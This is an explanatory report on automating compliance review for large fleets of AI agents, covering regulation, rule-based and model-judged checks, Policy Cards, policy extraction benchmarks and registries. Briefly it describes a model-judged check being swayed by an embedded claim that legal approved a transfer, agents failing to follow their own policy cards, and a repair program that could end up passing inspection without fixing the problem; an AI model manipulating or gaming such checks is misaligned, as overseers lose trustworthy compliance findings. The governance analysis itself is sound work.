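# Automating compliance checks for large numbers of AI agents

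## Why reviewing agents one by one stops working

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions step by step and carries them out by calling tools, which are functions that do things like query a database, send an email or run a shell command. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and sort IT requests. Because agents handle personal data and money and access other people's systems, they have to follow laws and company policies, and somebody has to check that they do. Traditionally, a person reads a form about each system and approves it, which works for ten agents but not for two thousand. Automated compliance is the attempt to have software do most of this work: keeping the list of agents, assessing how risky each one is, and testing what they do against the rules.

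### What the reviewer has to sign off

There is no consensus on what counts as an AI agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote for organisations deploying agents. The framework instead describes features that agents commonly share. They plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. An agent consists of a model, written instructions (the prompt), tools, usually some memory, and the protocols that connect it to its tools and to other agents.

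In a fixed program for handling refunds, a developer writes the steps: look up the order, pay if the amount is under 50 euros and the order is less than a month old, and otherwise pass the case to a clerk. A reviewer can read that code and list every path through it. An agent doing the same job starts with a plain-language instruction, the customer's message and a list of tools. The model picks a tool, such as the order lookup, and the surrounding software runs it and returns the result. This repeats until the model treats the task as finished. Nobody writes the sequence of steps in advance, and the same request may lead an agent with an email tool to contact the warehouse on some days but not on others.

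One clean test run is weak evidence about the next run, so a reviewer can approve only what an agent is able to do and how much freedom it has in doing it, not what it will do. IMDA calls these the action-space (the tools and the permissions on them) and autonomy. But the action-space can be too wide to be worth listing, because some agents can use a whole computer and browser to do whatever a person could do by clicking and typing.

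An approval covers only the version of an agent that the reviewer saw, so it can go out of date without anyone noticing. For compliance purposes, an agent becomes a different agent when somebody edits its prompt, swaps its model or gives it another tool. A prompt edit takes a minute and does not look like a software release. Changes also come from outside, when a supplier updates the model or the owner of an external tool changes that tool. At the accounting firm PwC's Singapore office, one of IMDA's published cases, the team that builds the agents watches for model changes and puts updates through formal change management, so that users don't have to deal with them. IMDA added recommendations on change management to the current version of its framework, on the grounds that small changes can have outsized effects.

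Even with enough reviewers, testing each agent separately will not reveal some of the ways agents can fail when they work together. IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to close complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above some threshold. Each agent could pass its own review even though the two conflict.

### Where the queue forms

The manual process has four stages in most descriptions. First, the owner of a proposed agent fills in an intake form stating the agent's purpose, the model and tools it uses, and the data it reads. Specialists in security, privacy, law and compliance then assess the risk and decide which controls the agent needs. Next, an authorized person approves the agent. Finally, reviewers check periodically, perhaps once a year, whether the form still describes the agent.

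Overseeing even a simple agent can involve many people. PwC Singapore's system for drafting sections of internal reports involves four parties. A use-case owner confirms that the business needs the system and stays accountable for its use. A technology risk team supports the assessment and advises on controls. The team that builds it handles design, guardrails and monitoring, and subject specialists approve the drafts.

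Reviews queue at the second stage, the assessment, because it needs a small group of specialists who also serve every other project in the company. Any number of owners can fill in forms at the same time, and approval is quick once the file is complete. The assessment also takes judgement. IMDA lists ten factors, five bearing on how bad a failure would be and five on how likely it is. Checking whether the agent can write to the database or only read it may take a minute, but assessing the complexity of a system in which several agents hand work to one another can take an afternoon. A vague answer on the form sends the file back to the owner to wait again. Deloitte's *Automating Agentic AI Governance for Banks* proposes, as the test of a good record, that a reviewer can reach a decision from it without going back to the owner, which suggests that reviewers usually do have to go back.

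Deloitte also predicts that current methods will become the main bottleneck for organisations that want thousands or tens of thousands of agents. Deloitte is a consultancy that advises on this service, and it gives no measured review times to support its prediction.

Large companies have already stopped giving every agent the same review. MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels of agency. Lower levels get a lightweight review, middle levels go through an AI impact assessment, and higher levels escalate to an architecture review and, where appropriate, testing. This shortens the queue for simple agents, but assessors still have to review the middle and higher levels. MSD has decided that monitoring is not enough for the highest levels, so it is building software that enforces policy while agents run, and wants it in place before enabling agents at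 those levels.

### A sum with invented numbers

The following figures are illustrative. An organisation has 2,000 agents, each agent changes six times a year, and each change needs an eight-hour review:

2,000 × 6 × 8 = 96,000 hours a year

A reviewer has about 1,600 working hours in a year, so the organisation needs 60 reviewers who do nothing else.

With ten reviewers, the organisation would finish 2,000 of the year's 12,000 reviews and end December with a backlog of 10,000. Worse, an agent that changes six times a year changes every two months on average, so a review delayed longer than that will probably cover a version that no longer exists. The organisation can hold every change until it is reviewed, in which case the agents fall behind the needs of the business, or it can let changes go live unreviewed, which tends to happen without anyone deciding on it.

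Automated compliance checks test whether an agent, its data or its action meets a stated rule. If they clear 90% of the reviews with no human involved, the remaining 1,200 take 9,600 hours, which is work for six reviewers.

The main reason to automate is to cut the number of reviewers from 60 to six, but the calculation overstates the benefit, mainly because it leaves out errors. If 5% of changes break a rule, or 600 a year, and the checks miss one in ten of those, then 60 rule-breaking changes go live each year recorded as compliant. These are false clearances. Human reviewers miss things too, so the organisation would have to measure their miss rate before it could call the automated process no worse. The checks can also raise false alarms by flagging changes that meet the rule, which affects reviewers' time more than safety. Each additional 1% of changes wrongly sent to a person adds 120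 reviews, or 960 hours, which is more than half of one reviewer's annual hours.

The sum also leaves out upkeep. People have to write the checks, test them, and rewrite them when a rule or a tool changes. If that takes six engineers, the team grows from six to twelve. The remaining reviews are also likely to be the hard ones. If they take sixteen hours each, they will need twelve reviewers instead of six, in addition to the engineers. The sum also covers only changes. Reviewing all 2,000 agents by hand once a year, at eight hours each, would take another ten people.

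Even the pessimistic versions of the example need well under the 60 reviewers that the manual process requires. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that 90% of reviews can be cleared automatically, for which there is no general evidence. Dayos, an automation company whose case appears in IMDA's framework, lets an agent close about 60% of its internal IT tickets without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of those every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not touch the last 10%. These figures show how much one company chose to automate, but they do not carry over directly because handling IT tickets is different from reviewing agents. If 60% of reviews were cleared automatically, the example would need 24 reviewers.

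The most doubtful assumption is probably that each of the six changes a year needs a review. Correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt surely doesn't. An organisation could reduce the load by reviewing only material changes, but a person or a piece of software would still have to check every change to decide whether it is material.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Less of this reviewing is currently compulsory than the literature tends to suggest, partly because several dates have moved during the year.

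The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL gives employment screening and credit scoring as examples from Annex III, the Act's list of standalone high-risk uses. An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore likely to count as high-risk, unlike one that books meeting rooms. For high-risk systems, the Act covers logging (Article 12), human oversight (Article 14), the duties of deployers, who use a system rather than supply it (Article 26), and registration in an EU database (Article 49).

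The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed most of these duties because technical standards and national authorities were running late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, rather than on 2 August 2026, the date papers from early 2026 usually give. The new dates apply to deployers as well as providers, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), although market surveillance authorities still gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

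It is less clear whether the duty to register is also delayed. The recital that explains the delay names Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and the registration article is in Section 5. But Section 1 contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, and until those apply it is hard to see what a company would have to register, so in practice the duty is probably delayed too. The amending law simplifies registration for systems in the listed areas that a provider judges not to be high-risk. Providers must still register these systems, and they must document their judgement before putting them into service.

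The amending law also gives a grace period to high-risk systems that were lawfully on the market before the relevant date. The grace period lasts until the system's design changes significantly, at which point the provider must meet the full duties. This helps providers of medical devices with stable designs, but it may not last long for an agent whose prompt and tools change every couple of months, depending on what counts as significant.

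In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other regulators replaced the main guidance for American banks on model risk, the risk that a bank relies on a faulty quantitative model. The old guidance dated from 2011, and papers about agents still cite the Federal Reserve's version, SR 11-7. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope as "novel and rapidly evolving", and the regulators will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the general expectations on risk management and governance still cover agents.

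The second text, which deals with agents directly, is a framework that the OCC issued for its bank examiners on 4 November and announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI in general. OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank hands over and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises what a bank "may" do under the framework, including assessing each use case before deployment and again after material changes, and keeping a complete inventory. The law firm stresses that the framework sets no enforceable standards, but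 a bank that expects an examiner to ask about its agents will presumably do much of this anyway.

Singapore has both a voluntary framework and guidelines for its financial firms. The government launched IMDA's voluntary framework at Davos on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Version 1.5, released on 20 May and updated on 5 June, incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework advises organisations to assess and limit risks before deployment, keep named people accountable, build in technical controls, and inform and train users.

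The guidelines for financial firms come from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator. According to Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, they date from 7 October 2026, apply to all financial institutions and explicitly cover AI agents. The same entry gives 7 October 2027 as the date when the parts on oversight and risk management systems take effect. Controls over the life cycle of an AI system follow a year later, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Monetary Authority of Singapore published AI risk management operationalisation handbook*. Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* describes the November 2025 draft, in which those controls included human oversight, testing, monitoring and change management.

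Much of the reviewing that companies do in December 2026 is therefore either their own policy or preparation for 2027 and 2028. These texts require or recommend assessments, logs, oversight and up-to-date records, but none requires an eight-hour human review for every change, so software could produce much of the evidence.

### How many agents there will be

The later dates fall in a period when forecasters expect agent numbers to rise steeply. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, predicted in April that the average Global Fortune 500 company will have more than 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. It also reported that only 13% of organisations think they have the right governance for agents.

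That is roughly ten-thousandfold growth in three years. Gartner's press release doesn't explain how the firm got the number or define an agent, and Gartner sells advice on managing the sprawl it predicts. The figure is easier to believe if it includes small assistants that employees build for themselves. It may, since Gartner advises setting rules on who may create and share agents. Its other forecasts also predict growth, but less dramatically. Gartner (2025) expected 40% of enterprise applications to include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% at the time of the forecast. In July, Gartner (2026) predicted that agents would outnumber human salespeople ten to one by 2028, and that fewer than 40% of those salespeople would say the agents had made them more productive. These are all forecasts, and actual counts are hard to get because many organisations have no reliable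 inventory of the agents they already run.

IMDA reaches a similar conclusion without making a forecast. Its framework states that "continuous human oversight over all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale". This refers to watching agents at work, which is more demanding than approving changes because an agent may run thousands of times between changes. The statement carries some weight because IMDA is a government agency with no compliance software to sell, and it insists in the same document that humans remain accountable for what agents do. It advises organisations to keep human approval for significant checkpoints, such as irreversible actions, and to add automated monitoring.

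If Gartner's forecast is right, the earlier calculation gives 7.2 million hours of review a year for one company, or 4,500 reviewers. Clearing 90% of changes automatically would still leave work for 450. To need only six reviewers again, the company would have to settle all but 1,200 of its 900,000 changes automatically, or about 99.87%. Even at a tenth of the forecast, 15,000 agents, it would need 45 reviewers with 90% of changes cleared automatically. An organisation growing at anything like this rate has to automate more than the easy reviews, and how much more it can automate depends first on how many of its rules a machine can test.

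## Which rules can be turned into automated checks

A machine can test a rule if somebody can specify what evidence would show whether an agent followed it, and the machine can get that evidence. "Personal data may leave the company only for an approved purpose" sounds like an easy rule to test. An online shop might apply it to an agent that emails suppliers and delivery firms.

### One rule, written twice

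A fixed-rule check is code that always gives the same answer for the same input. To write one, a programmer has to swap each phrase in the rule for something a computer can look up. "Personal data" becomes a label on certain database fields, such as name and home address. "Leave the company" becomes a recipient outside the company's own email domains. "Approved purpose" becomes a row in a table of permitted combinations of agent, recipient and purpose. The check runs just before the email tool sends anything:

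```
if the recipient is on a company domain:               pass
if no field in the email has the label "personal":     pass
if (agent, recipient, purpose) is in the table:        pass
otherwise:                                             block
```

The check relies on the recipient, the labels, the agent's stated purpose and the table, any of which can be wrong. If a customer types "leave it with my neighbour, I'm in hospital until Friday" into the order notes and nobody has labelled that field as personal, the check will falsely clear the agent to send the notes to a marketing firm. It will also falsely clear the agent to send a courier a list of birthdays if the agent gives "delivery" as its purpose, because the code only compares that word with the table. False alarms often come from an outdated table. If the legal team approves a new courier on Monday but the table doesn't change until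 Friday, the check blocks four days of legitimate deliveries.

These mistakes are at least consistent. An engineer who finds one can reproduce it, change a line of code and confirm the fix, then test the new version on last month's emails before deploying it.

A model-judged check gives the same job to a language model. The model receives the rule, the email with its attachments, the recipient, the agent's task and a description of each approved purpose, and returns pass, fail or unsure, with a reason. It would probably flag the hospital stay, and might well flag the birthdays as something a courier doesn't need, even if nobody had labelled either.

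But a model can pass an email on one run and fail the same email on the next. It may miss a person whom the text identifies only indirectly ("the only dentist in the village"), or flag a variety of rose because it has a woman's name. A line stating that the legal department has already cleared the transfer may lead a model to pass the email, while the code above ignores it. Without the list of approved purposes, the model will tend to guess what a sensible company would approve. Errors are also harder to fix, because there is no faulty line to change. An engineer has to reword the prompt and rerun the whole test set, since the new wording may fix one case and break two others.

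Most companies would probably want both kinds of check, running the code first because it takes little compute and can decide all the internal emails on its own. Requiring an outgoing email to pass both checks reduces false clearances but adds false alarms. As a made-up example, if the checks missed 10% and 20% of violations and their errors were independent, only 2% of violations would get through, but false-alarm rates of 3% and 5% would combine to almost 8%. The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because both checks rely on the same list of approved purposes.

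### Words without a threshold

"Approved" refers to a decision that somebody has made and written down, while "appropriate" usually refers to one that nobody has made yet. A law that requires appropriate safeguards leaves the company, and later a regulator or a court, to decide what is enough given the risk and the cost. Lawmakers often do this on purpose, because a single threshold would suit some companies badly and go out of date. "Proportionate" is harder still, because it involves weighing things with no common unit, such as a customer's privacy against the fraud that a background check prevents.

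When a law uses a vague term such as "appropriate", a programmer can always pick a number to test. If a shop decides that 90 days is an appropriate time to keep chat logs, code can check exactly whether each log follows that rule. But the code tests only the shop's interpretation of the law, which a court may reject even if every log passed.

A model can offer an opinion on whether 90 days is appropriate, but it is hard to find out how often such opinions are right. Measuring errors requires cases with known answers, and experts may disagree about the answers to this kind of question. Marino and Lane (2026) argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that algorithms will eventually handle all compliance with AI law, but they concede that grey areas, if they exist, put the idea's value and viability at risk.

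One way around the problem is to automate the clear cases and send the rest to a person. The shop could pass logs that it deletes within 30 days, fail those it keeps for over a year, and have a person decide anything in between. Each decision goes into a table, where the system can look it up when a similar case arises. Vague rules can gradually become testable this way, but the savings depend on how often similar cases recur.

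### Keeping the rules in a file

Policy as code lets a company with hundreds of agents avoid scattering its rules through hundreds of programs. Engineers write the rules in their own files, under version control, and a separate engine evaluates them. Software engineers already use this practice to control access to cloud systems, with special-purpose languages such as Rego and Cedar.

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a format of this kind for agents. Each Policy Card accompanies one deployed agent and is written in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read. Each rule names a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect (allow the action, deny it or require escalation to a person). The card also lists time-limited exceptions and who approved them, what to log and for how long, and which clauses of the EU AI Act and other frameworks each part addresses.

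One example card governs a British bank's payments agent. The agent may pay up to £2,000 to a familiar payee if the customer has passed the identity check, there is no sanctions match, the device is reasonably trusted and the risk score is below 0.70. Payments with a higher risk score must go to a person, as must payments of £1,000 or more to a new payee. A failed identity check or a sanctions match blocks the payment.

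The conditions are precise, but they leave gaps and can conflict. A low-risk payment of £500 to a new payee meets none of the three rules in the paper, and neither does one of £3,000 to a familiar payee. A small payment from an unexpected location can satisfy both the "allow" rule and the "escalate" rule. The paper prints only a selection of the card's rules. An engine could deny any payment that no rule covers and apply the stricter rule when two conflict, but somebody has to decide that it should. Mavračić also supplies a validator, a program that checks whether a card has every required section, sensible dates and a permitted effect for each rule. The validation steps in the paper don't include a search for gaps or contradictions.

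The risk score has a fixed threshold of 0.70, but a statistical model presumably produces the score, so a check that looks entirely mechanical can depend on a model's estimate.

Mavračić validated cards for banking, medical triage and military mission planning against the format, which shows that it can hold rules from quite different fields. The paper does not measure whether agents obey the cards, so the banking card's 1% limit on rule-breaking payments is a target, not a result. Mavračić leaves translating cards into Rego or Cedar to future work. How well a card works will depend largely on what enforces it. Mavračić envisages both gateways between agents and their tools and agents that check themselves against their own cards. A gateway can refuse a payment whatever the model has decided, but an agent that checks itself may fail to follow its card, as it may with any other instruction.

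### Getting the rules out of documents

Somebody still has to write the rules. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), who work at the data-storage company Pure Storage, tried to extract them from documents that development teams produce anyway.

In this system, a language model reads product requirements, technical designs and prompts from the source code, and picks out sentences that state a security rule. It sorts the rules into four groups: inputs the agent may accept, inputs it must refuse, outputs it may give and outputs it must not give. A second model checks the sorting. The system then adds examples from the documents to produce a "policy tree" in which every rule links back to its source.

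Next, a model compiles the tree into two prompts, one for judging the agent's inputs and one for judging its outputs. Each contains the rules with examples of compliance and violation. Security engineers approve the prompts, reject them or ask for changes. Once the agent is running, a model receives the prompt with each message and returns a label and a short reason. Ordinary code then uses the label to allow the message, block it or raise an alert.

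In the human resources (HR) example, the input classifier allows "Update my address on Workday" but blocks a message that contains a street address. It also allows "Send to sample@gmail.com" because the personal data is anonymised. A check for the shop's rule would have to determine what is being sent to that email address, which the message alone doesn't show.

Kholkar and Ahuja tested extraction and enforcement separately on two real internal systems, one for HR and one for a security operations centre (the team that watches for attacks). For extraction, security engineers wrote the correct rules by hand, and the test measured how many of those rules each model found.

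| Model | Rules found, HR | Rules found, security operations |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 53.3% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 17.8% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3 405B | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 2.8% |

The best model missed almost half of the HR rules and four-fifths of the security rules. In both systems, it scored zero on rules about inputs the agent must refuse, which are arguably the most important rules for security.

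Enforcement went better. The test used 100 inputs and 100 outputs per system, with known correct labels and including deliberate attacks. GPT-4o labelled 73% of inputs and 71% of outputs correctly for HR, and 70% and 68% for security operations. The small model Qwen3-1.7B scored between 59% and 66%. The even smaller Gemma 1B scored between 32% and 42%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

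Kholkar and Ahuja consider GPT-4o's results good enough for a first line of defence, with people reviewing ambiguous cases. Whether that is right depends on how many of the 27 wrong answers per 100 HR inputs are false alarms, which annoy employees, and how many are false clearances, which let through something the policy forbids. An accuracy figure doesn't show this split.

The engineers asked for small changes to both sets of prompts and then deployed them, which saved the security team time. This is hard to reconcile with the extraction results. A reviewer can easily spot a badly worded rule in a draft, but not a missing one. To find missing rules, the reviewer has to go back to the design documents, and the system was supposed to save them that work.

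Both o1 and GPT-4o date from 2024, and current models would probably do much better. Outsiders can't repeat the test to find out, because the full set of company documents is confidential.

### The Inspector and the Mechanic

Checks like these leave repairs to people, but Marino and Lane want to automate the repairs too. In their design, a program called the Inspector receives information about an AI system and determines whether it complies with a given law. If it doesn't, the Inspector passes a diagnosis to a second program, the Mechanic, which changes the system's code, data, model or documentation and then calls the Inspector again. The loop repeats until the Inspector finds the system compliant, and starts again at the next scheduled inspection. The Inspector may use fixed rules, a language model, test suites or any other method that works.

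At the online shop, the Inspector might find that the email agent can send customer data to a marketing firm with no approved purpose. It would name the permission and the rule it breaks, the Mechanic would remove the permission, and the Inspector would confirm the repair. An output of "non-compliant", or an overall score of 70 out of 100, would not show the Mechanic what to fix.

Marino and Lane set three requirements for the information the Inspector receives:

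- It must be complete. For the AI Act that means facts about data governance, human oversight and accuracy, but also the system's intended use and whether it is open source, because those help decide which rules apply. If a fact is missing, the Inspector may wrongly find the system compliant.
- It must be current. Marino and Lane hold that data even a fraction of a second old raises the risk of error.
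- It must be attestable, meaning that somebody can verify it when it comes from an untrusted source, such as a supplier describing its training data. Sometimes they must do this without seeing the data, which is still an open research problem.

Marino and Lane consider the first two technically feasible but difficult to organise. Completeness may be the hardest for a company with thousands of agents, because an Inspector cannot examine agents or tools that nobody has reported to it.

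The Inspector must also be accurate, and fast enough to finish before the agent changes again. Marino and Lane worry most about wrong findings of compliance, which they call false positives because they count "compliant" as the positive result. Kholkar and Ahuja count a violation as the positive result, so they would call the same mistake a false negative. Anyone comparing published error rates has to check which result each paper counts as positive.

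The choice of measure matters as well. Marino and Lane ask for high precision, which under their convention is the share of compliance findings that are correct. Take an organisation with 12,000 agent changes a year, of which 600 break a rule, and checks that miss 60 of those. If there are no false alarms, the checks clear 11,460 changes and are right about 11,400:

11,400 / 11,460 = 99.5% precision

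Most changes comply, so a check that passed every change would still be 95% accurate. The share of violations that the check clears, here 10%, is therefore more revealing than its accuracy.

The Mechanic is the more speculative half of the design. It needs tools to fix every possible defect, including ways to retrain a model on better data or make it "unlearn" something, and some of those tools don't exist yet. It has to account for side effects, because a repair that reduces bias may also reduce accuracy. Its output should be ready to deploy without human testing, since waiting for people would lose much of the speed of automation.

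The two programs can also get stuck in a loop, with the Mechanic repeatedly reporting a repair and the Inspector rejecting it. Marino and Lane want the surrounding software to detect this and perhaps pause the AI system. A loop that ends too easily may be more dangerous, because a Mechanic that keeps trying until the Inspector accepts its repair can end up with one that passes inspection without fixing the problem. An outside auditor or a regulator could run the Inspector as an independent check, but the company might then withhold details needed for a precise diagnosis.

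Marino and Lane have not built any of this. They also propose a benchmark of complete AI systems, some compliant and some not, labeled by human experts. The full loop will have no measured error rate until someone builds that benchmark.

### How much of the work could disappear

Legal scholars disagree about how far automation can reduce the cost of compliance. In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025), a law professor at Georgetown University, expects the cost to fall so close to zero that it no longer works as an argument against regulation. Ohm reasons that compliance is mostly simpler legal work, which language models already speed up. Ohm finds that the AI Act mainly requires collecting information, analysing datasets and writing documentation, and that AI can do at least part of every burdensome task in it.

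Ohm cites a Hamburg trial court case about LAION, a nonprofit that had compiled links to billions of online images, which AI developers used to gather training data. German law allows copyright owners to opt out of data mining in a "machine readable" way, and some had opted out only in their websites' ordinary terms of service. The court reasoned that this was enough, because current AI can find and understand such terms. On that view, a rule in plain prose can already count as machine readable, although this is one trial court's reading.

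O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) agree with much of this in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, but they expect more work to remain. They write mainly about laws for AI developers. The tasks they consider automatable include safety evaluations, automated red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), parts of cybersecurity and incident reports. They also include tasks common to any company, such as following changes in the law, turning them into internal procedures, training staff and writing to regulators.

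Automation would not replace physical work, such as guarding a data centre, or any work the law requires humans to do, such as red-teaming. If a law makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model, faster software won't shorten the wait. Firms would still bear opportunity costs when a rule keeps them from using their resources more profitably.

They reply that they expect the costs automation can't remove to be larger than Ohm predicts, and that costs have not reached zero yet. A forecast about later years is little help to a lawmaker deciding whether to regulate this year.

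Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a compliance cost. Ohm includes the effort of interpreting rules, assessing and documenting, but not the cost of changing a product or a company's behaviour. O'Keefe and Frazier include the cost of re-engineering a product to meet a standard. Both sides could be right about the online shop, where checking emails and keeping records might become almost free, but rebuilding the agent so that it stops sending birthdays would still cost money.

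On the rest, O'Keefe and Frazier have the better case. Ohm concedes that ambiguous rules are hard to automate, as are rules that require people to consult one another, such as scrutiny by a board. That is a large concession, because so many rules ask for "appropriate" measures. Ohm's evidence is also more about what models can read and write than whether the result is true. A model can write a fluent account of the shop's data controls in seconds, but someone or something still has to check that the controls exist. Ohm replies to sceptics that if AI is too unreliable for routine compliance, that is a reason to regulate it more strictly. That may be right, but the company would still have to do the compliance work by hand.

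The possible savings are also smaller than the debate suggests, at least for a typical firm. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that the average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. Automation matters more where compliance work would otherwise grow with every new agent.

### Laws that wait for the software

To address the timing problem, O'Keefe and Frazier propose an automatability trigger, a clause that brings a law into force only once software can handle compliance cheaply. Their sample clause, which uses placeholder figures, belongs to a hypothetical bill against exporting the weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) of any model that could greatly help a non-expert to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect a month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that a suitable tool existed. The tool would have to tell whether a model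 falls under the law, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each, for no more than $10,000 per evaluation. It would also have to be available to every affected firm on fair terms and produce a summary that people can review.

The idea is partly a political bargain. O'Keefe generally favours more regulation than Frazier does, and the trigger offers people who want less regulation a delay while offering those who want more a commitment to the law. It would also protect small firms, because the law would not apply until an affordable compliance tool existed.

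Much depends on the Secretary's decision. *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, a shorter version of the argument published in Lawfare, concedes that nothing in the sample draft forces the Secretary to decide, so an administration hostile to regulation could stall. A better draft could set a deadline.

Even a willing Secretary would struggle to establish the error rates. To show with 95% confidence that a tool misses at most 1% of the models the bill covers, a tester would have to run it on about 300 of them without a miss, and there probably aren't that many. Testers would also have to determine the right answer for each model through the manual evaluation that the tool is meant to replace.

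In the podcast discussion *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?*, Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) take up another weakness. Firms that don't want the law have a reason not to build the tool that would activate it. O'Keefe replies that an agreement among firms not to build it would probably be illegal, and that outsiders could build it on openly available models. Frazier expects governments to pay for it. A New Jersey gun law is a discouraging precedent, however. Passed in 2002, it would have limited handgun sales to "smart guns", which only an authorised user can fire, starting three years after such guns went on sale. That gave opponents of the law a reason to keep smart guns off the market, and the state repealed most of the law in 2019, before the restriction had ever applied.

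A law protects nobody until its trigger is met. Lawfare's partial defence is that AI too weak to automate compliance is probably also less dangerous, at least where the danger grows with general capability. Some dangers don't, and in the podcast Frazier gives the example of a companion chatbot that manipulates young users, which needs little computing power. O'Keefe accepts that triggers suit only problems where a catastrophe is unlikely before the compliance tool exists, which makes pathogens an odd choice for the sample bill. O'Keefe and Frazier also note that someone trying to build a dangerous model could use the evaluation tool to measure their progress.

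The obvious fix is a backstop date, and Frazier suggests in the podcast that the law could start anyway after, say, 18 months or three years. The European Union recently considered a similar arrangement for the AI Act's high-risk duties, although it depended on standards and other support being ready, rather than software. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the Commission proposed that the duties start six or twelve months after it confirmed that adequate support existed, and no later than fixed dates in 2027 and 2028. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* objected that this gave businesses a "moving target", since the Commission could make the duties start before the fixed dates.

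The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* reports that members preferred fixed dates for predictability. The Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records the final vote in June, 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions. The resulting law kept the backstop dates and dropped the trigger. Companies that need to plan would probably object to an automatability trigger too, because it would also make the dates less predictable.

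O'Keefe and Frazier's second proposal could work without a trigger. A firm that properly uses an approved compliance tool could face fewer inspections, or regulators could presume that it complied unless they had evidence to the contrary. A firm that fed the tool incomplete or misleading information would lose the protection. In the strongest version, using the tool would be conclusive proof of reasonable care, so a person harmed because the tool wrongly cleared a firm could not sue for negligence.

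Firms might focus on passing the tool's test and neglect the law's purpose. When Rozenshtein raised this concern in the podcast, Frazier answered that automated compliance doesn't reward firms for a particular result and only makes an existing task cheaper. But the paper proposes fewer inspections and protection from lawsuits, which are both rewards. If regulators take this approach, they will need to keep testing the approved tools on cases the firms have not seen.

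A company can more easily use a trigger for its own policies, because it controls both the check and the start date. The shop could adopt its rule on personal data now, have people apply it to the riskiest emails, and extend it to every agent once the automated check has passed its tests. To do that, it needs to know which agents it has, what each one is for and which tools each can use.

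## Registering an agent automatically

The online shop's email agent needs an agent record, a structured entry listing its owner, purpose, model, tools, data access and risk tier. The shop keeps its records in a registry, a database of the agents that someone has declared. Software can draft much of a record from the agent's files and cloud account. A person has to supply the rest, including the approved purpose, which the shop's rule about personal data depends on.

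### From first build to complete record

Suppose a developer in the logistics team builds the agent in an afternoon. The first version is a folder with a prompt, a settings file that names the model, and code for two tools, one to look up orders and one to send email. The developer deploys it to the shop's cloud account, where it runs under a service identity (a login for software) that can read the customer database. A script can then open the folder, query the cloud account, and draft the record.

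| Field | What software can read | What a person must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The account that deployed the agent | The person who answers for it |
| Purpose | A rough description, from the prompt | The purpose the business has approved |
| Model and version | The model name in the settings file | Nothing, if the name refers to a fixed version |
| Tools | The tool list in the code | An explanation of any tool with a vague description |
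| Permissions | The access rights of the service identity | Whether the agent needs all of them |
| Data classes | Labels on the tables and files within reach | Classes for anything without a label |
| Risk tier | A provisional tier, calculated from the other fields | A decision in unclear cases |
| Off switch | The identity or deployment to disable | Who may use it, and what to do about unfinished work |

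The permissions can show that an agent has more access than its developer intended. The order tool returns only names and addresses, but the service identity can read the whole customer table, including birthdays. If the script recorded only the tools, a reviewer would not learn that a small change to the order tool could expose the birthdays.

Software can identify who deployed the agent, but that person may be a contractor who leaves in March. The owner should be whoever is responsible for the emails, probably the head of logistics, and somebody has to get that person's agreement.

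Purpose is probably the hardest field to automate. A language model could read the agent's prompt and draft a purpose such as "arranges deliveries with couriers", which might be a fair description. But the prompt contains what the developer told the agent to do, which the business may never have approved. If the recorded purpose comes from the prompt, checking the prompt against it will rarely find a mismatch. The owner can still use the draft as a starting point and correct it.

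Automation works better for data classes if the data is already labelled. When an employee builds an assistant in Microsoft's Agent Builder and uploads files for it to use, the software gives the assistant the strictest label on any of the files, or the company's default label if that is stricter. The shop could apply the same rule to database tables, but not to the order notes, which nobody has labelled.

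An off switch can be a simple button. Administrators of Microsoft's registry, for example, can block an agent for the whole organisation and unblock it later. If the shop built the agent itself, disabling the agent's service identity cuts off its access to orders and email. If the agent is stopped between two emails to a supplier, somebody still has to deal with the supplier.

Once an agent's record is filled in, a fixed-rule check can confirm that no field is empty. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a check that rejects an agent at deployment if its record lacks a purpose, a risk class or an owner. This ensures that the record is complete, but it doesn't ensure that it is true or useful. For example, an agent would pass if its owner entered "logistics" as the purpose.

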